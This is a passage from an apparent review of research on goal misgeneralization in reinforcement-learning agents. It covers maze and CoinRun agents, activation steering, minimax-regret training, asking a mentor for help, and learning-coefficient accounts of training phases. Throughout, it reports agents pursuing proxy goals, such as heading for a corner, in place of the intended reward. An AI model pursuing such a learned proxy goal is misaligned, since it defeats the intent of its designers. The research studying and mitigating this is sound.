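*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The agent has 3.5 million weights and was trained with the cheese placed in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

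In many mazes the cheese is on the way to the corner, so the mouse's path doesn't show which one it is pursuing. Mini and colleagues looked for mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. They sampled 10,000 mazes and dropped those without such a square and those with the cheese in its usual region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor summary of this agent.

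To see what decides the outcome, the team fitted a statistical model (a logistic regression) that predicts from a few distances whether the mouse will reach the cheese. Three distances were consistently useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

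The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Using all three, the model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That removes a little under two-fifths of the errors, so the choice is far from random, though much of it remains unexplained.

The team then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through computes 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. By eye, the team found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location. They ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in these channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, it changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square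 in 11% of cases when the locations matched and in 40% when they differed. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location and a little other information.

The team could also steer the mouse by raising one activation out of 32,768, which often sent it past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. Across all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the mouse's probability of taking each correct step towards the target averaged about 0.65 with this edit, and about 0.70 when the team edited all 11 channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also carry information about the cheese's location in other ways. Steering became harder as the target got further from the path to the corner, so the mouse evidently still tended to head for the corner after the edit.

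In another test, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activity as the mouse moved around. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference, calculated from two versions of a maze with the reachable corner at different heights, made it more likely to head for the corner. Both edits worked when applied together, which suggests that cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are at least partly separate. However, adding the first difference didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the second didn't reduce corner-seeking.

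A good objection to calling the 11 channels part of a goal is that they might simply record where the cheese is. A false record would mislead any agent that wanted cheese. Some of the team's own results fit this reading. Subtracting the cheese difference often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a difference taken from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place. The edits show that the cheese's location influences the mouse, which would not be true of a simple corner-seeker, but they don't show that the team has found a stored desire for cheese.

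*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an independent inspection of the same network, found something that looks even less like a goal. In the last convolutional layer, high activity in channel 121 amounts to "go up". When the channel was very active and the cheese was in its usual region, the cheese was almost always above the mouse, and the mouse went up. When the channel was very active but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes but usually missed the cheese. In a test on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful, setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%, which shows that the channel causes some of these failures.

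On this account, many components each make movement in some direction more likely, and the final layers add up their effects. The components favored movement toward the cheese during training, but in new mazes some of them favor movement toward the corner instead.

### A different arrangement in Heist

The maze mouse has only one kind of object to find, but an agent in the Procgen game Heist collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. A later study trained a smaller network on this game for about 800 million steps. The researcher then put the keys and the gem in separate arms of a maze and removed the locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It went to the blue key first in about 93% of trials.

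In this network, the same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths. Their activity was strongly negative at the start of a level and rose as the agent collected things. The researcher could therefore redirect the agent by adding one constant to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, perhaps because the higher activity resembles a later stage of the game. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first 52% of the time, which has no good explanation yet.

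Zeroing the activity for part of the maze kept the agent out of that part, even after the researcher swapped the objects around. So the cheese channels may be specific to a game with a single target. The evidence is limited to one small network, mostly at one point in its training. The added constants also push the network's activity outside its normal range.

### What a path to the corner can show

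*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which behaviour could in principle reveal an agent's goal. The agent must see everything relevant, act optimally for its goal and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Small testbeds easily meet the last condition, but the others are a problem because these agents do not generalize perfectly. If the mouse walks to the corner in a new maze, it may be pursuing the corner, or it may be seeking the cheese and generalizing poorly.

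Perceptual errors and goal misgeneralization are easily confused. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that an agent trained to play Minecraft attacked, and often killed, a villager standing still under the leaves of a tree. The paper counts this as goal misgeneralization, but it also explains that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. If that explanation is right, the agent misperceived the villager and its goal hadn't changed.

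The other example comes from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), in which the policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The training gridworld always had its goal in the top right and its lava in the same place. A reader could tell from the tree alone that the agent had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. This is a good argument for readable policies, but under the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, getting stuck looks more like incompetence than a wrong goal.

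Inspecting a network's internals also requires interpretation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that searching a network for goals runs into conceptual problems, just as watching its behaviour does. For example, the measurements of the cheese channels are consistent with both a motive and a record of location. Inspection can still rule out some explanations. The colour-channel results show that the 2022 agent's choice doesn't prove a general preference for colour.

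### One proxy goal or several drives

A single proxy goal describes some agents' behavior well. "Go right" describes the CoinRun agent even beyond the end wall. The two maze agents trained with the cheese in the smallest regions, a single square and a 2-by-2 block, didn't pursue cheese outside the top right region at all.

A single goal poorly describes the agent that Mini and colleagues studied. In their mazes, predicting that the agent goes to the corner would be wrong at least 71% of the time, and predicting that it goes to the cheese would be wrong 29% of the time. A rule based on three distances is wrong 18% of the time. Going to the top right region would not have earned full reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. A pull towards the corner from far away and a pull towards the cheese from nearby would have worked well together. This suggests that the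 number of drives an agent learns depends on how much its training levels varied.

Supporters of shard theory, the idea that training produces many drives that become active in different contexts, see the maze mouse as evidence for their view. But the mouse could instead have one fixed goal that values both the cheese and the corner, with later rewards counting for less. Such an agent would care how many steps away the cheese is but would have no reason to care about the straight-line distance, because nearby cheese behind a long wall can take as long to reach as distant cheese. So if straight-line distance affected the mouse's choice, that would favour the shard reading.

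Mini and colleagues report that effect, but it is the weakest of their three. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and made no difference on a second batch of mazes. Among the 13 maze networks they compared, the weight on this distance was zero in three and slightly positive in one, while the weight on the number of steps was negative in all of them. There is strong evidence for more than one pull, but still little evidence against a single goal with two parts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures such leanings with preference scores, which a later section covers.

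People also disagree about whether separate drives would last. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that they are a real stage in how agents form values but argues that further optimization pushes an agent towards one overall goal. The maze mouse can't settle this, because it has no memory and shows no sign of planning.

Searches for planning in trained agents have had mixed results. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, found that an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms plans internally, although it has no built-in planner. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looked for similar planning in a network of about 5 million weights that plays a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. It found reflexes that an experimenter could partly redirect to other goals, but no long-range reasoning that could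 be redirected this way.

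## A theorem about goal misgeneralization and its test

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study how rare evidence against a wrong goal can be before training stops correcting the agent, a question the CoinRun and maze demonstrations left open. They prove that ordinary training can leave an agent with a wrong goal when the evidence against it is rare enough, and that training with a different objective cannot. They then train networks in three small gridworlds to test how closely the results match the proofs.

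### Levels that separate two goals

The theorems compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the top left corner of the maze. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training in that level never penalizes a mouse for heading to the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. The definition requires only one such policy because a mouse heading to the corner may reach the cheese by chance.

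A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. The original CoinRun and corner-maze agents were trained with α at exactly 0.

Two assumptions apply throughout. The agent can see the whole level, and the reward is correct in every level, including the rare ones.

### Why a high average return permits the wrong goal

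Standard training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels. It never quite finds that policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as finding some policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem states that if α is at most ε, at least one of these nearly optimal policies is optimal for the proxy at deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

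The proof constructs the policy level by level. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. In training, the policy loses at most 1 in a share α of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α, which is at most ε. At deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

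Suppose that 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.005) and that training stops within 0.01 of the best average return (ε = 0.01). For simplicity, suppose also that there is no discounting, so the best policy earns 1 in every level, and that a mouse that always goes to the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse's average return in training is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 0.995, which is within 0.01 of the best, so training can stop with this policy. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the mouse's average return in deployment is 0.1.

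The theorem shows that such a policy is acceptable, but not that training will find it. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 and is just as acceptable. Which of the two a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover. The condition on α is also stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes the largest possible loss in each distinguishing level. If pursuing the proxy lowered the score by only 0.1 per distinguishing level, the wrong policy would stay within 0.01 of the best average even if 10% of training levels were distinguishing.

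### Why a low worst-case regret rules it out

Now imagine an adversary that looks at the agent's policy and picks whichever distribution of levels makes its expected regret as large as possible. Minimax regret, a criterion that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, favours the policy whose regret is lowest under this treatment. The second theorem says that if a policy comes within ε of that minimum, its average return is within ε of the best on any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. The proof has four steps:

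1. The agent sees the level, so a single policy can act optimally in all of them. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret at deployment cannot be higher than its worst case.
4. Regret at deployment is the best average return minus the policy's own, so that difference is at most ε.

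The mouse that always goes to the corner passes the first test and fails the second:

| Who picks the levels | Share of distinguishing levels | Return of the corner policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training mix | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Deployment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Adversary | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This result doesn't depend on the share α, and the designers don't have to know what the proxy is. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. So any training method that protects against every shift must produce such a policy, whatever objective it uses.

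The guarantee weakens when its premises don't hold. If the adversary only comes within η of the highest regret, the bound on the loss grows from ε to ε + η. The first step of the proof also fails if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse gets one try. Over an even mix of the two, its regret is 0.5 whatever it does. The lowest worst-case regret is then 0.5, so the objective doesn't reward reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels, even those where the mouse could easily achieve zero regret.

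Simply minimizing the agent's return would not work, because the adversary would choose levels that no agent can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze. For most training mixes, mazes with the cheese walled off made up about 80% of the adversary's stored levels, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. Agents trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An unsolvable level causes no regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret does not favor such levels.

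### Three mazes and an approximate adversary

The experiments use 13-by-13 gridworlds modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in the others.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and apart from it in the others. Reaching either object ends the episode. The agent's input marks the dish in six separate channels and the cheese in only one, which nudges the network towards following the dish.
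- Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests in levels that are roughly non-distinguishing, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the others.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and included 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained every agent with PPO, for 200 million steps in the first two games and 400 million in the third. They repeated training with several seeds (eight in the corner maze) and then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The methods differed only in how they chose training levels.

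Domain randomization, the standard method, draws fresh levels from the fixed mix and so aims at a high average return. The other two methods, from a family called unsupervised environment design, approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps drawing new levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096 levels. The agent learns only from levels in the buffer. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used, applying 12 random edits such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, no edit moved the cheese or changed the number of keys, so ACCEL could multiply the distinguishing levels it found but couldn't create one from an ordinary level.

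Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The sampled estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level instead. The researchers also calculated the best return exactly, from the shortest path to the cheese or, in Keys and Chests, by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection. Nobody could do this in a realistic task, but the exact calculation shows how much of a failure is due to bad estimates.

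### How much contrary evidence was enough

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized when distinguishing levels were rare, as the first theorem allows. To prevent this, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so they had not simply failed to learn.

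The regret-based methods usually needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, 1% was enough for all of them, and less was enough for some. ACCEL with exact regret generalized well in all three games at every positive α, down to 0.00001. At that α, domain randomization generates only about 16 distinguishing levels in 200 million steps, out of about 1.6 million levels in total. This assumes that each of the 256 mazes running in parallel is replaced once per round of training.

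The trained agents were still not true minimax-regret policies. The researchers took one agent from each setting in the corner maze and tested it in 122 copies of a level that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with the better methods collected the cheese in more locations, but some agents still failed when it was on certain squares. A perfect adversary would have found those squares and trained the agents on them.

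The failure of domain randomization is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any account of learning predicts that very rare examples have little effect. The composition of the buffers is better evidence, because it shows the mechanism the second theorem depends on. With one exception, the regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the underlying mix, and in most cases this was enough to make the agent generalize correctly.

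The thresholds do not carry over from one testbed to another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite CoinRun as a case where 2% was enough, although some failures remained. The thresholds in their own games differ by a factor of ten. Counting levels instead of percentages doesn't reconcile the figures. In CoinRun, 2% of the training set was about 2,000 levels, which the agent saw repeatedly, while 10% of the levels in a corner-maze run is about 160,000.

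The threshold also moves within a single game. When the researchers marked the dish in one channel instead of six, even domain randomization became fairly robust at small α. Nothing in the first theorem corresponds to the number of channels, which affects only what the network finds easy to learn. Longer training helped a little too. With α at 0.001, domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps, which fits the theorem, since more training should shrink ε. At lower α, however, 1.5 billion steps did less good than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. (These longer runs used three seeds.)

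A correct reward in a few levels may not be enough, and it helps for a designer to seek out the levels where the agent does badly. Neither 2% nor 10% can be assumed to be a safe proportion for another system.

### Two ways the adversary fell short

The exception was Keys and Chests with sampled regret, where ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization. Chests are scarce in this game's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there, and the highest return recorded can be well below the best possible. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.8, the agent has never got more than 2.0, and it now averages 1.9. Its true regret is 0.9, but the estimate is 0.1, and the level drops out of the buffer. ACCEL then makes the problem worse by filling the buffer with variants of the levels that the faulty estimate ranks highest.

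This violates the theorem's premise that the adversary comes close to maximizing regret, so η is too large for the bound to guarantee much of anything. The diagnosis is unusually secure because ACCEL did well in the same game when the only change was giving it the exact best return.

Better regret estimates are therefore the obvious remedy, but they are hard to get. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) find that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that larger environments make this worse. They propose a new measure that did better in their tests, especially as the environments grew. If estimation does get harder with size, regret-based training will probably work less well in larger environments than it did in a 13-by-13 maze.

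The other failure occurred at very small α, where every method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually broke down in at least some games. At α = 0, even that method has no distinguishing level to copy. In the theorem, the adversary can serve any level in the space, whereas PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this explanation by changing what ACCEL could edit. When the last of the 12 edits moved the cheese to a random square, or decided at random whether keys or chests would be scarce, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either estimate of regret. So ACCEL had lacked access to the right levels. Designers need enough foresight to build a generator that can put the cheese outside the corner, even if they don't suspect that the corner is a proxy.

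No experiment here tests the premise that the reward is correct in rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in those levels. If so, an adversary that selects them would train the agent heavily on the designers' mistakes.

### Asking an expert at deployment

If no level available before deployment separates the two goals, no method of selecting training levels can help. The missing information must then come from another source, such as an expert the agent can consult when it meets something unfamiliar.

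Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when this can work in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach 0 as runs get longer, while the agent asks in a shrinking fraction of steps.

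Their first result is negative. In general, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1, which means that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many small sections and sets the right action in each one independently, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and if there are also far fewer sections than steps, the small losses from its wrong guesses add up to a catastrophe.

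The positive result requires two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, "local generalization", is that the harm from using the mentor's advice from a similar situation is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The algorithm follows a standard learner by default, but asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. Under these conditions, both regret and the rate of asking go to 0.

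In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to MDPs in which some errors are permanent and the agent is never reset. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. If each situation is described by n numbers, the number of questions the agent asks over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10 and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constants. The algorithm also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs.

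CoinRun shows what happens without one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Tu Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on standard levels and a second, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on random-coin levels and let it request the expert's action for one step at a time. In their first set of methods, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed that it was unsure. All five versions did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

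The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, trained on standard levels, that took as input either the screen or the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer. It worked better than the methods based on uncertainty, but asking at random moments also clearly beat those methods and roughly matched the detector, probably because random requests often come early enough to be useful.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two networks on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than the other methods, and even better than the expert alone. The network given the screen called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second network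 had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels lay.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That goes a little too far, because they examined only one late layer, and researchers who edited a CoinRun network in 2020 found that it did detect coins, at least at the end of a level. A network may well detect a coin in its early layers and discard the information before it chooses an action. Either way, training on the proxy seems to have removed the information the agent needed to know when to ask for help. The theory requires that nearby situations call for similar actions, and near its output this network apparently represents a level with a coin in the middle much like a level without one.

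*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in a larger study, which compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, again performed well. Deciding from the raw observation generally worked better than deciding from the agent's internal features. The study's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin, so the results are more about asking for help in general than about wrong goals. In both studies the expert was a program available at every step, whereas a human supervisor would answer less consistently and lose patience with frequent requests.

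### Looking at deployment levels without rewards

The remaining possibility is to let the agent see some deployment levels in advance but give it no rewards there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary method called Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After standard training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE then produced two reward functions that both fit the original training data but differed in the new levels. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

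The researchers tried two ways of using the pair. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of both rewards. For the other agent, a person looked at two pictures, one typical of a high score under each reward, and picked the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with that reward. The agents' success on 50,000 test levels was as follows:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
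|---|---|
| Random mix of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, with one choice by a person | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement, comparing gains over the agent that just moves right (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). That agent, in the first row, gets the coin more than half the time. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without the score of an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, it is hard to tell how many of those misses were due to the wrong goal and how many to saws and enemies. The ACE agent also had some practice in the new kind of level, which the standard agent did not.

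One game with two candidate goals can't support the title's claim of a solution to goal misgeneralization. The choice between two pictures worked because one of the rewards was the intended one. In a richer environment, many more rewards would fit the training data, and the right one might not be among the candidates. Outsiders also can't easily check how ACE finds its candidates, because the algorithm is not public.

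*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) supports the underlying idea in classification. It trains several predictors that agree on the labelled examples but must disagree on unlabelled ones from the new setting, then uses a few labels to choose between them. The method is meant for cases where a misleading feature matches the label perfectly in training, as the end of the level matches the coin. But *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) shows that such methods are sensitive to the choice of architecture and pretraining. So the network's inductive bias affects which goals appear among the options, even when a person is ready to choose between them.

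## Predicting what is learned from the course of training

The first theorem of the previous section shows that a policy with the wrong goal can be good enough to end training, but not whether training will find it. An old guess is that training favours the simplest goal that earns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, explains this guess geometrically. In a space of three weights, a policy that needs one weight to have a specific value occupies a plane, while a policy that needs two occupies only a line, so a search is more likely to find the first. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

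Two studies from 2026 take up these ideas. Elliott and colleagues turn the first idea into a theorem about complexity and test it on their mouse. Jason Brown and Edward Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on one goal after another and model the lasting effect of the earlier goal.

### Complexity as a count of the weights that work

Elliott and colleagues build on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models such as neural networks. Their Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w) over the settings w of the network's weights. After n episodes it has updated this to the posterior:

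posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) × exp(−n G(w))

Here G(w) is the regret of the policy with weights w, estimated from those episodes. In ordinary statistics, the exponential would be the probability of the data. Reinforcement learning supplies rewards instead, so Elliott and colleagues follow a rule from control theory and make probability fall exponentially with regret.

Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and a policy's posterior probability is the total over all the settings that produce it. A policy can therefore have a high posterior probability because its regret is low or because many settings work almost as well as its best one.

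For a network with two weights, a and b, counting those settings means measuring the area where regret is below a small tolerance ε. If the regret is a² + b², this area is a disc around zero, and cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks it 100-fold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through the example of a²b², where the regret is zero whenever either weight is zero. The low-regret settings then form a cross, and within a square running from −1 to 1 in each weight, the same cut in ε shrinks the cross's area only about sixfold.

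*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses this rate of shrinkage as a measure of complexity. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε to the power λ, the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the cross. Roughly speaking, halving the tolerated error takes λ more bits of precision. If every weight mattered separately, λ would be half the number of weights, or about 100,000 for the mouse's network. Networks have far lower values because many changes to their weights don't affect what they do.

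### When a simpler policy beats a better one

After n episodes, the posterior has mostly abandoned settings whose regret exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n. The volume that remains is about (1/n) to the power λ. Taking minus the logarithm of the region's total posterior, before normalizing it, gives the free energy formula:

F = nG + λ log n

G is now the regret at the minimum, the logarithm is natural, and the learner prefers the region with the lower F. For a simple policy 1 and a better but more complex policy 2, the difference is

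F₁ − F₂ = n(G₁ − G₂) − (λ₂ − λ₁) log n.

The first term grows faster than the second, so the better policy eventually wins. The learner switches at the critical sample size n*, where the two terms are equal:

n* / log n* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂)

Suppose the coefficients differ by 98 and the regrets by 0.05. The right-hand side is 1,960, which gives an n* of about 19,000.

| Episodes | Cost of the simple policy's extra regret | Cost of the better policy's extra complexity | Preferred policy |
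|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 677 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 500 | 903 | Simple |
| 19,000 | 950 | 966 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 971 | Better |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,128 | Better |

The odds depend on the exponential of the difference, so the switch is abrupt. The leading terms give odds of about five million to one for the simple policy at 19,000 episodes, and about six trillion to one for the better policy at 20,000. Elliott and colleagues therefore expected training to move in jumps, with λ rising at each one.

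The theorem requires that no episode's return exceed the best expected return from its starting point. The mouse's room satisfies this because every action has a fixed result. A lottery violates it because a lucky ticket pays more than any policy earns on average. At a local minimum that is not optimal, the proof needs another condition, on the variance of the regret estimates, that must be checked case by case. The comparison of policies 1 and 2 relies on this condition because policy 1 is not optimal. The proof also assumes that the policy is an analytic function of the weights (a strong form of smoothness), but the mouse's network uses ReLU units, which are not smooth at zero.

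### The mouse learns in stages

The test environment is the mouse's 11-by-11 room, a cheese-in-the-corner maze with no inner walls. Elliott and colleagues varied the share of levels with randomly placed cheese (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7) and the discount factor (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99), and ran training with 14 or 15 random seeds for each of the twelve combinations.

The mouse usually learned first to move up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw. Next it learned to go to the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. A program assigned the network to a phase when its action probabilities were close enough to those of that phase's ideal policy.

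To estimate λ, the researchers added noise to the trained weights while pulling them towards low regret and back to their starting values, then measured how far regret rose on average. They did this for 25 models with random cheese in 60% of levels and a discount of 0.98, because most runs with these settings showed both jumps. The regrets below were calculated from the rules of the game for perfect versions of the three policies.

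| Policy | Regret | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 0.51 | 28 | 6 |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.37 | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 0 | 329 | 85 |

The estimate rose sharply at each jump, as predicted. The overall size of the weights grew steadily, so λ isn't just tracking weight size. Elliott and colleagues also ruled out a linear relation between λ and regret.

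They then repeated some estimates using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The last two policies both have zero regret in those levels, but the transition between them often showed up as a spike or a change of slope. These estimates were much noisier, but they suggest that λ can detect a change in policy that does not affect the mouse's score in those levels.

The absolute values are less reliable. The estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret, so the noisy copies of the cheese-seeking mouse had an average regret of about 0.33, nearly that of a perfect corner-seeker. They therefore covered a much wider neighbourhood than the definition calls for. The sampling method is also probably biased by an unknown amount.

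### Skipped phases and the timing of the jumps

Some runs went directly from the first policy to the last, skipping the corner-seeking phase. The mouse always skipped this phase with a discount of 0.99 and random cheese in 60% or 70% of levels, and sometimes skipped it with a discount of 0.98 and random cheese in 70% of levels.

The free energy formula allows for these skips. It favors the middle policy for a while only if the switch to that policy would come before the switch from it to the last one, so the first fall in regret must be large enough compared with the second. The first fall shrinks relative to the second as random cheese becomes more common and as the discount approaches 1, which matches where the skips occurred.

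But the numbers in the table don't fit so well. The rise in λ divided by the fall in regret is about 700 for the first jump and about 540 for the second. These thresholds are in the wrong order, so the formula predicts that the posterior should skip the middle policy here too, but 23 of the 25 models passed through all three phases. The thresholds would be in the right order if the true coefficient for the last policy were about 390 instead of 329. The mismatch is a reason not to read the formula quantitatively, but given the doubts about the estimates, it doesn't refute the formula.

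Timing is a bigger problem. With these values, the posterior should leave the first policy after about 5,000 episodes, but each gradient step in the experiment used at least 9,600. Elliott and colleagues fitted a separate equation to the observed times:

steps before the corner-seeking phase = −180 + 688 × (share of random cheese) + 15.1 / (1 − discount)

The equation explains 99.3% of the variation, with errors of at most 9.1%, and gives about 990 gradient steps for the settings in the table. Elliott and colleagues chose its form and coefficients after seeing the runs, so its accuracy isn't evidence for the theory. The sign of one term is also awkward, because they argue that more random cheese gives the mouse a stronger incentive to leave the first phase, yet in the equation more random cheese delays the next phase.

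### From the posterior to gradient descent

No one has yet proved the link between the posterior and gradient descent, which Levine calls a central open question, so the mismatch in timing is less surprising. Gradient descent has to move from one region of weight space to another and can get stuck on the way.

Some evidence suggests that gradient descent also favours low λ. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. Each change lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss.

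In every run with the mouse, λ fell gradually late in the last phase, while the policy hardly changed. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. Larsson models training as a noisy walk among settings with zero loss and finds that the walk should drift towards regions where good settings are more plentiful, which means lower λ. The model assumes an analytic loss and equal noise in every direction. Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the walk converges to it. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) also uses the learning coefficient to relate gradient descent to the posterior.

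### Simplicity as an explanation of wrong goals

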